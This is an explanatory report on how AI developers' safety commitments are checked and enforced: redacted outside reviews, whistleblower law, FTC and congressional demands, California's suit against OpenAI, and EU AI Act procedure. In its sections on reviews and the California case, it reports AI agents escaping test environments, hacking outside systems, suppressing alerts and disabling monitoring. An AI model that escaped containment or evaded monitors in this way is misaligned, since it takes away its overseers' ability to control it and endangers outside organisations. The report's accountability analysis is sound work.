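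METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. rud.is had already noted that Anthropic admits in the published report to gaps in coverage and simple ways of disabling the monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version. Anthropic wanted to keep the details out of search engines and training data, where a future model could pick them up. That is a good reason to withhold them, but without them even a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

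The withheld examples weakened one of the reasons for Anthropic's conclusion, but the conclusion still held because of the models' limited capabilities. METR's opinion therefore favours Anthropic against an allegation that it understated the risk. It also supports an allegation that Anthropic's public account made its monitoring look better than it was, though the accuser would still need the examples themselves to prove it. The finding applied in July, and because it depends on limited capabilities, it may not hold for the newer models Anthropic has released since.

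### Reading a conclusion without its evidence

METR's next review raised the same problem more sharply. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* noted that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

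Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) published in full. He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the risks METR was worried about. In a redaction statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposted in German, METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

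A list like that is valuable, and not every agreement allows one.

| Review | What the developer may withhold | What the reviewers may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | Any nonpublic information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it to a significant degree |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |
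| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information in a broad public summary of a 61-page private report | They could not independently disclose the redactions |

An example shows why the last column matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a safeguard failed, and an evaluator would find 60% of real failures and never report a false one. If the evaluator can publish everything, a clean report lowers the chance of a failure to about 15%. If the developer would redact half of the failures found and the evaluator couldn't mention the redaction, the same report lowers the chance only to about 23%. If the evaluator can disclose that it had to cut something important, the reader can at least tell a redacted report from a complete one.

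Redaction is much less of a problem for unfavourable findings, because a developer has little reason to let an outsider exaggerate its failings. METR's finding that Anthropic understated its acceleration was published even though Anthropic had the right to redact the evidence, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

A reviewer that sometimes rejects the developer's reasoning deserves more trust when it agrees. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. That criticism required no confidential information, since anyone can see that 16 is a small sample. Readers can check a reviewer's logic even when they can't check its facts, and they should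 give more weight to a conclusion that follows mostly from public evidence.

The reviewer may not know everything either. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it could compare what the public would see with the fuller text. But an unredacted draft contains only what the company put in it. Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review the August 2026 report with access to internal documents. A developer's own model is an odd choice of independent reviewer, but it did find a serious omission. Its review called the report mostly candid but found that it left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it, though it didn't have to.

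A redacted report is better used to obtain other evidence than to support a formal finding of breach directly. Even though the accused developer made the redactions, it may fairly object that nobody can test a conclusion whose basis is secret. This problem doesn't arise if the regulator can obtain the full report.

### What the accord and the law require

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is the closest thing to a common audit requirement. Its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, and later agreed to hire one by 31 December. This commitment is easy to check, but it is also easy to meet, because the phrase itself does not rule out an auditor that sells the company's products or one that sees only documents the company selects.

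ITPro reports that OpenAI said its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. On a generous reading they do, because Apollo will examine whether some of OpenAI's safeguards work. Anyone alleging a breach would have to argue that assessing "safety practices" includes checking whether the company follows its own rules. That is a natural reading, but the accord doesn't name anyone who could rule on it.

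NPR reported that no law yet requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator, and the EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers do so. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe any role that outside evaluators played, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The state's newer laws, which set rules on registration and record-keeping, apply only to the auditors.

Congress could change this, but the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal and places no duties on auditors or developers. Anthropic shared its own variation on the act with Congress, and the draft leaked. It was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. A federal law that displaced SB 53 could remove the duty to follow a published framework, the basis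 of the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. Whether outside audits could make up for that loss would depend largely on whether the auditor had to give the regulator its full report, including the parts the developer redacted for the public.

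## Whistleblowers, subpoenas and lawsuits

When a developer wants to keep evidence private, even from embedded evaluators, that evidence usually comes from employees who report it, or from authorities and courts that can demand it.

### What the law protects

California's general whistleblower law forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority to investigate it. It protects employees even if they were wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

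This protection became much more relevant to safety commitments when SB 53 took effect, because an employee who reports that a large developer broke its own framework is now reporting a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this is also true of an employee who reports misleading statements about the framework, or safety incidents that the developer should have reported but didn't.

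An employee has less legal protection when reporting a broken promise that isn't part of the framework. Suppose an Anthropic engineer told the Attorney General that staff had used a new model for capabilities research on the fifth day of the company's voluntary 14-day wait. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't illegal in itself, so the engineer would need reasonable grounds to think that Anthropic had also misled the public.

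SB 53 also lets "covered employees" report a lawful activity if they have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These are employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It isn't clear who counts as covered. LawAI thinks the term could mean only part of a safety team or, on a broad reading, everyone who works on information security.

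The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a covered employee report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

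If the developer dismisses the employee, the burden of proof can shift to the developer. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons. A court that thinks the developer's explanation is 60% likely to be true would accept it under the usual civil standard but should reject it under this one.

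### What the law leaves out

SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the Attorney General, but that ban might not cover an agreement that only restricts public criticism.

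SB 53 doesn't protect contractors. Legislators took them out of the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. LawAI says the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation either. These gaps are serious because developers rely on both groups for safety work. A contractor who noticed this spring that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off could have lost the work for reporting it, and would probably have had no claim under SB 53.

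The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, which wouldn't deter a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, since the employee can seek damages and legal fees. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would fill some of these gaps by covering contractors and former employees and protecting reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

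### Corroborating a tip

A tip often helps investigators most by showing them what to ask for. Suppose an engineer tells the Attorney General that a manager switched off a monitor on 12 October to meet a deadline. A subpoena for "all records about monitoring" would start months of argument about its scope. A request for that monitor's settings history from 10 to 14 October is hard to refuse. The history should show who changed the setting and when, and messages from the same days might show why.

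If the records prove the point, the engineer may never have to testify. But a request for only those records could reveal who gave the tip, so the investigator might ask for all of October's records instead.

The investigator also needs to find out how the engineer knows about the change. An engineer who saw it can testify to it, but if the engineer only heard about it from a colleague, a court may exclude the testimony as hearsay. Three employees with the same story may amount to one source if they all heard it from the same person. If the history shows the monitor running on 12 October, either the engineer is wrong or someone has altered the records. The monitor's own output for that day should help settle which.

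### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the attack.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the leak. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to him on Signal. A week later OpenAI fired the three researchers.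 Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

The three fired researchers said they were given different reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said she was told it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

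OpenAI answered on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter" the three had published. The company said it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself.

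The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The three were among OpenAI's most outspoken safety staff, so retaliation is plausible. But OpenAI was investigating a leak, which gave it a motive unrelated to their views. It has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private.

If the three sued under SB 53, their messages to Greenblatt would probably not help them, because the law doesn't protect disclosures to a researcher at a nonprofit, but their internal warnings might. Balesni had talked to a board member and a senior executive about a proposal to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. The researchers would need to show that these warnings disclosed a danger the law covers and contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI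 would then have to meet the stricter standard. The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's investigation file, the written policy, and records of how it treated other staff who used Signal or opened the wrong email. The vanished messages could hurt either side, since neither can show whether they contained secrets.

Even proof of retaliation wouldn't show that OpenAI had broken a promise about its models. It would matter to future accusers mainly for its effect on other staff. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess". thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called those rules a key early test, because OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant it. OpenAI's later agreement with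 Apollo contains such rules, but they limit Apollo to approved staff and would do little to reassure employees who are afraid to talk.

### Demands that a company has to answer

A letter from a member of Congress may look as serious as a subpoena, but a company can legally ignore it.

| Demand | What it can compel | How the company can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from a member of Congress | Nothing | Ignore it, or choose what to send |
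| Subpoena from a congressional committee | Documents and sworn testimony on a subject within Congress's powers | Negotiate or refuse, at the risk of contempt proceedings |
| Subpoena from a state attorney general | Documents and testimony relevant to an investigation | Object to the scope or burden, and make the state ask a court to enforce it |
| Civil investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it, and make the agency go to court if it refuses |
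| Discovery in a lawsuit | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony, including from third parties | Object, and ask the judge to limit the request |

A company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If a lawyer writes a memo on why a monitor failed, the company may withhold the memo and still have to produce the monitor's logs. This privilege gives companies a reason to have lawyers run their investigations after an incident. Congressional committees don't consider themselves bound by it, though they often respect it.

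Trade secrets have weaker protection. A company normally has to hand over relevant ones, but it can ask the authority or judge to keep them confidential. OpenAI might therefore have good grounds to keep a model's design from the public but not from a regulator.

The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and Curi (2026) broke the story for Axios the next day in *Scoop*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and seeks records of safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. This combination suits a deception case because investigators can check what the companies told people in their marketing against the incident records.

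The FTC also plans to question senior executives and later send demands to other AI companies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Records from those companies would be especially useful because OpenAI and Anthropic don't control them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said the executives would testify before Congress, but the FTC takes testimony for its own investigations.

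Congress may soon issue more subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and that Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. A committee can publish what it obtains, which helps accusers who have no subpoena power. But its members may care more about a dramatic hearing than about establishing which version of a safety framework was in force.

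### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means it has reason to believe them but may not know them first-hand. Plaintiffs often plead this way when the defendant holds the records. It lets a case begin without lowering what the plaintiff must prove at trial. If OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the case early, the judge will generally assume that the alleged facts are true and decide whether they would amount to a violation of the law. A ruling for the state at that stage would not be evidence that OpenAI did what the state alleges.

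The main allegations need different kinds of proof.

| Promise or duty | Conduct alleged | Main evidence | What the state still has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances of strict control over experimental tests | OpenAI tested dangerous models, without their usual protections, in an environment they could escape | OpenAI's announcement of the attack, and Hugging Face's records | What each assurance covered, when OpenAI gave it, and that it was likely to mislead |
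| Assurances of constant oversight and robust monitoring | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped | OpenAI's account of when it learned of the attack, its later reports on monitoring, and internal alerts | Which signs existed, who saw them and when |
| OpenAI's internal policies | It kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate | Policies, approvals and messages, mostly held by OpenAI | What the policies required at the time, and who decided to continue |
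| The duty not to create a public nuisance | OpenAI repeatedly lost control of agents, some of which entered other organisations' systems | OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents, and the affected organisations | How many incidents endangered outsiders, and whether the danger outweighed the value of the tests |
| The duty to answer subpoenas | OpenAI sent mostly public or redacted material | The state's own correspondence | That OpenAI had no right to withhold the rest |

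The attack is the best-documented part of the case. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Hugging Face therefore couldn't have shaped its first account to incriminate OpenAI. It published a technical timeline on 27 July. Records like these can show when the agents got in and what they did there, and OpenAI's logs can show where they came from, but neither shows what OpenAI had promised the public.

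OpenAI also disclosed that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. A developer can have a legitimate reason to remove safeguards, such as finding out what a model can do, but without them OpenAI was relying on the test environment to contain the models. If OpenAI had described that environment as secure while knowing that agents could escape, the state would have a strong deception claim.

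"Ignored or missed" combines two different allegations. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but if they saw the signs and carried on, somebody knew that the public assurances were unreliable. The New York Times' report that executives had dismissed earlier warnings suggests that the signs were ignored, but to prove that, the state would need the warnings themselves or a witness who gave or received one.

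The state also relies on OpenAI's later research. The Associated Press reported that the complaint cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a November study in which more capable models were harder to supervise. Both are good evidence of weaknesses in the monitoring, but they can't show that OpenAI knew of those weaknesses months earlier, when it was giving its assurances.

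The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but others sound serious. The state alleges that agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state needs a list of the incidents with dates and targets, as well as OpenAI's definition of losing control.

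The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to provide that kind of information and instead answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If OpenAI withheld the rest without a valid objection, the state could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas. Now that the state has sued, a judge can also rule on each refusal during discovery.

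### Why deception and nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent under this law, the state need only show that it was likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive, or find a customer who relied on the assurances and lost money. But it does need an assurance more specific than "we take safety seriously", which would be nearly impossible to disprove. Evidence from a single night could disprove "we monitor every test continuously".

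The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. OpenAI can answer that developers learn to make dangerous models safe by testing them. The state can reply, without opposing all testing, that OpenAI could have learned as much with less danger to others if it had isolated the tests better.

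SB 53 would have been awkward to use for the same case. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The state could still have alleged that OpenAI broke its framework, but it would have faced the arguments about wording that followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

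California wants only $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court might instead count misleading statements or the people they reached, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for a court order to change how the company tests its models. That order could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

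Private groups can sue under the same law, but they must show that they lost money or property. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint opens with press reports of attacks and other incidents involving AI agents. These reports can support an allegation at the start of a case, but at trial the nonprofits would need witnesses or the records behind the stories. If the case reaches discovery, they could demand those records without a regulator's powers.

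### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published reports on the attack, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing more incidents.

Other developers have had such incidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. This is a poor defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people, and it could even help the state by suggesting that the danger was foreseeable. It may be a good reason for California to investigate Anthropic as well.

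The steps OpenAI took after July are relevant to what a court should order now, but they don't show whether its earlier assurances were true. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Whether honest reports should count against a company

Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI and other developers could reasonably conclude that if OpenAI had published less, the state would have had less to quote.

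Staying silent saves money only if the incident is unlikely to come out. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company R, and the cost is H if the company hides the incident and someone discovers it. If the chance of discovery is q, hiding is cheaper on average whenever

$$qH < R$$

If a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, reporting it is in the developer's interest only if discovery would hurt the developer more than five times as much as reporting would. With a 2% chance, discovery would have to hurt more than 50 times as much. OpenAI had little prospect of hiding the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already announced it. The incentive to hide is much stronger for a near miss inside the company, which may have no victim and only a few witnesses. Other developers could also learn from these near misses before anyone gets hurt. Good whistleblower protection helps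 by raising the chance that a hidden incident is discovered.

Reducing the penalty for an incident that a company reports promptly and completely would be better than banning all use of self-reported incidents. Under a ban, a company could report its worst conduct to stop the courts from acting on it, and California would lose much of its current case. With a reduced penalty, regulators could still order repairs and use evidence they obtained elsewhere, and victims could still sue. Companies that knew about the danger and concealed it, or lied about it beforehand, would get no reduction.

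Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Copying this for AI would require a clear definition of an incident. Otherwise, a developer could hide one serious failure among hundreds of trivial reports to regulators.

California already has a narrower rule for repairs. Its courts generally don't allow safety improvements made after an accident as evidence that the defendant was at fault. OpenAI has promised "more isolated" test environments since the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times, and could argue that the state shouldn't use this to show that OpenAI was negligent in using the old ones. The rule gives much less protection to the investigation that led to the repair, which is often what a company is most afraid to write down.

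Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. Unless such a system limits penalties or keeps reports confidential, a company's lawyers will have good reason to advise against using it. SB 53 already keeps developers' summaries of internal risk assessments confidential, so companies risk less by being candid, but the public must rely on the state to notice a breach and act on it.

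## The developer's right to answer

A fair procedure lets the accused developer see the case against it and respond before anyone decides, because its reply can greatly weaken evidence that looked strong. For example, an outside estimate of a training run's compute may prove much too high if the developer's log shows that the run was shorter than the accuser assumed.

The EU has such a procedure for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The AI Act contains part of it, and the details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August.

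### From a question to a case

Most cases will begin informally. The European Commission's AI Office prefers to check compliance through technical talks with developers, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If the talks aren't enough, it can use its legal powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

The mildest of these is a request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the documentation a developer must keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading reply. The law sets no standard deadline, and the developer can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for any errors in it.

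The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the reply is insufficient, or to investigate a *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models might cause. The Commission decides what access it needs and by when. The Implementing Regulation allows it to ask for source code, model weights, the computers that host the model and whatever access the developer's employees have, which is far more than OpenAI has given its outside assessors.

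The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other developer of such models, in at least the previous 12 months. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, would have trouble passing that check. The developer can also submit reasons for thinking an expert isn't independent.

The Commission can use both requests and evaluations before it opens formal proceedings, and neither is an accusation. Opening proceedings means it is considering a fine. It can still close the case without one, and can reopen it later if, for example, the developer's information turns out to be misleading.

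A case can also end in a settlement. If a developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The new commitment would be much easier to enforce than the original, but there would be no finding that the developer broke the original.

### Preliminary findings and the reply

The Commission must send a developer its *preliminary findings*, a written statement of the case, before it can impose a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The Regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing.

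The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. The developer's named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers, but they may not show it to the developer.

Access to the whole file matters because the findings might leave out evidence that helps the developer. Suppose the Commission's experts attacked a safeguard 200 times and the findings describe the 12 that got through. The developer's experts could look up the other 188. They might also find that all 12 came from one tester using settings that customers can't change. The developer's own engineers could best explain that, but they couldn't see the test records unless the Commission agreed to release a version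 without secrets.

Anyone who volunteers a document to the Commission agrees that the accused developer may get access to it under the same rules. The Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers, but only in exceptional circumstances, when the likely harm to the person who supplied it outweighs its importance to the defence. An employee considering handing over internal messages should therefore ask first what protection the Commission would offer.

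Companies that submit secrets have to identify them and may have to justify each one. If a company doesn't do so in time, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose information that a company claims is secret, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

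### Fines, refusals and court review

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The fine can be for breaking the Act's substantive rules, refusing access to a model, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or failing to answer a request for information properly.

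This lets the Commission act against a developer that withholds the evidence, but a fine for refusing access wouldn't show that the model was dangerous or that the developer had broken a safety rule. A developer that expected an evaluation to reveal something very bad might prefer to refuse, since the maximum fine for refusing is the same as for breaking a safety rule. The Commission's best response is probably to use its power under Article 93 to ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, because losing European customers could cost the developer much more than 3% of turnover.

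False information is harder to judge than a refusal to answer. Suppose a developer tells the Commission that its agents escaped from tests twice, and an investigator later finds five escapes. If the other three were in logs that nobody had searched, the developer was at least negligent. If its monitoring had never recorded them, the reply might have been an honest mistake, but the Commission could still ask whether such poor monitoring broke the Act.

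The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each request for information or other step in the investigation restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. A developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Rebutting the compute presumption

A developer can make a separate argument about compute long before anyone accuses it of a breach. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore treats the model as posing systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

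Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to Recital 112, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, developers allocate compute before training begins, so a developer may have to notify before the run starts. Suppose it reserves 10,000 H100s for a 60-day run and expects each to sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run will pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 29 and end at about 2.1 × 10^25. The developer knows this when it reserves the chips, so a notification on day 40 would be late. Erben and colleagues recommended requiring notification at this point, when the developer commits resources to pretraining.

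The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can add arguments that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines require those arguments to rest on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A developer might show that inefficient training left its model far behind the leaders on a wide range of tests. Evidence that the model had done badly on one test, or that the company had good safeguards, would be less persuasive.

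The developer has to convince the Commission, which must reject arguments that aren't well enough supported. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, even if training it took less compute than the threshold. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

A developer that uses the rebuttal accepts that training its model took more than 10^25 FLOP and argues that the model is not dangerous in the way the Act presumes. If it believes the run took only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it should instead argue that the presumption never applied, and support this with training logs and a rule for counting FLOP.

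The distinction also matters outside the EU procedure. Suppose a developer publicly promised to stay under 10^25 FLOP, then escaped the EU's stricter duties by persuading the Commission that its 2 × 10^25 FLOP model was harmless. The developer would have admitted breaking its promise, and its notification to the Commission would be excellent evidence for an accuser who could get hold of it. The Commission's public list of systemic-risk models would be much weaker evidence, because it can include models that the Commission designated on other grounds.

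### Six kinds of answer

Whatever the procedure, nearly every answer to an accusation falls into one of six types, and each needs different evidence.

| Answer | Example | Evidence that should support it |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser has misread the commitment | OpenAI's defence over GPT-5.3-Codex | Drafts, staff guidance and earlier decisions showing that the company already read the clause this way |
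| A newer text had replaced it | Anthropic's defence over its promise to define ASL-4 | Dated copies of both versions, the approval of the change, and a record showing that the conduct came later |
| The measurement is wrong | A developer says a run lasted 60 days, not 90 | Original logs, a record held by someone else such as a cloud invoice, and a calculation that others can repeat |
| An exception applied | xAI's defence that its honesty limit didn't cover a coding model | The exception in the text then in force, and any required approval, signed before the conduct |
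| Another safeguard was just as good | A developer replaced a promised human review with an automatic monitor | Tests of both safeguards on the same attacks, and wording that allows a substitute |
| The proof is confidential | A developer says an unpublished report shows that its safeguards worked | The report itself, shown to a regulator or independent expert, and a public statement of which fact it proves |

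Evidence from before the accusation is much stronger than evidence produced in response to it. If a manager approved an exception on 3 March, two days before the release, the approval shows that somebody applied the rule. A memo written on 20 March, after a newspaper had called, shows only that the company came up with a justification after the release.

A developer that says it used an equivalent safeguard often doesn't have a complete defence, because it is admitting that it didn't do what it promised. The defence works if the commitment promised a result, such as blocking a certain kind of attack, or allowed substitutes, as EU law does for developers that haven't signed the code of practice. If the commitment named a particular test, the developer broke it by running a different one, though the substitute might justify a smaller penalty.

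Confidentiality is a reason not to show evidence in public, so a developer that invokes it must also give one of the other answers. If the developer says only that it has confidential evidence of compliance, an investigator has nothing to check. The developer needs to state a specific fact, such as that the run ended on 12 May according to a confidential log. An expert can then read the log and confirm the date without revealing anything else.

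Developers often give several answers at once, which is reasonable if the facts they assert are compatible. For example, a company can argue that a rule didn't apply and that it complied anyway, but it can't credibly say that a monitor ran throughout October and that it had replaced that monitor in September.

### Whether the procedure is fair

The Commission's draft gave developers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, criticised the draft in April in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission settled on 21 days.

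Three weeks is short for a technical case, because the developer's experts also have to read the file in that time. The Commission decides whether to grant extensions. The association's objection to the 50-page limit is weaker. Each page may hold 4,700 characters, so the limit allows roughly 40,000 words of argument, not counting evidence.

CCIA Europe also opposed letting the Commission make developers switch off their logs of its access to a model. The final rules allow this where it is necessary to keep an evaluation confidential and reliable. The Commission has a good reason to want this power, since a developer that could see the test questions could train its model to pass. But without logs, the developer has no record of its own to challenge a bad result with. An independent party could address both problems by keeping the log sealed until the preliminary findings arrive.

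CCIA Europe objected most strongly to interim measures. The Regulation lets the Commission take urgent action before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence on its face indicates a breach. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models, that an implementing regulation can't create one, and that the developer would have no right to be heard first.

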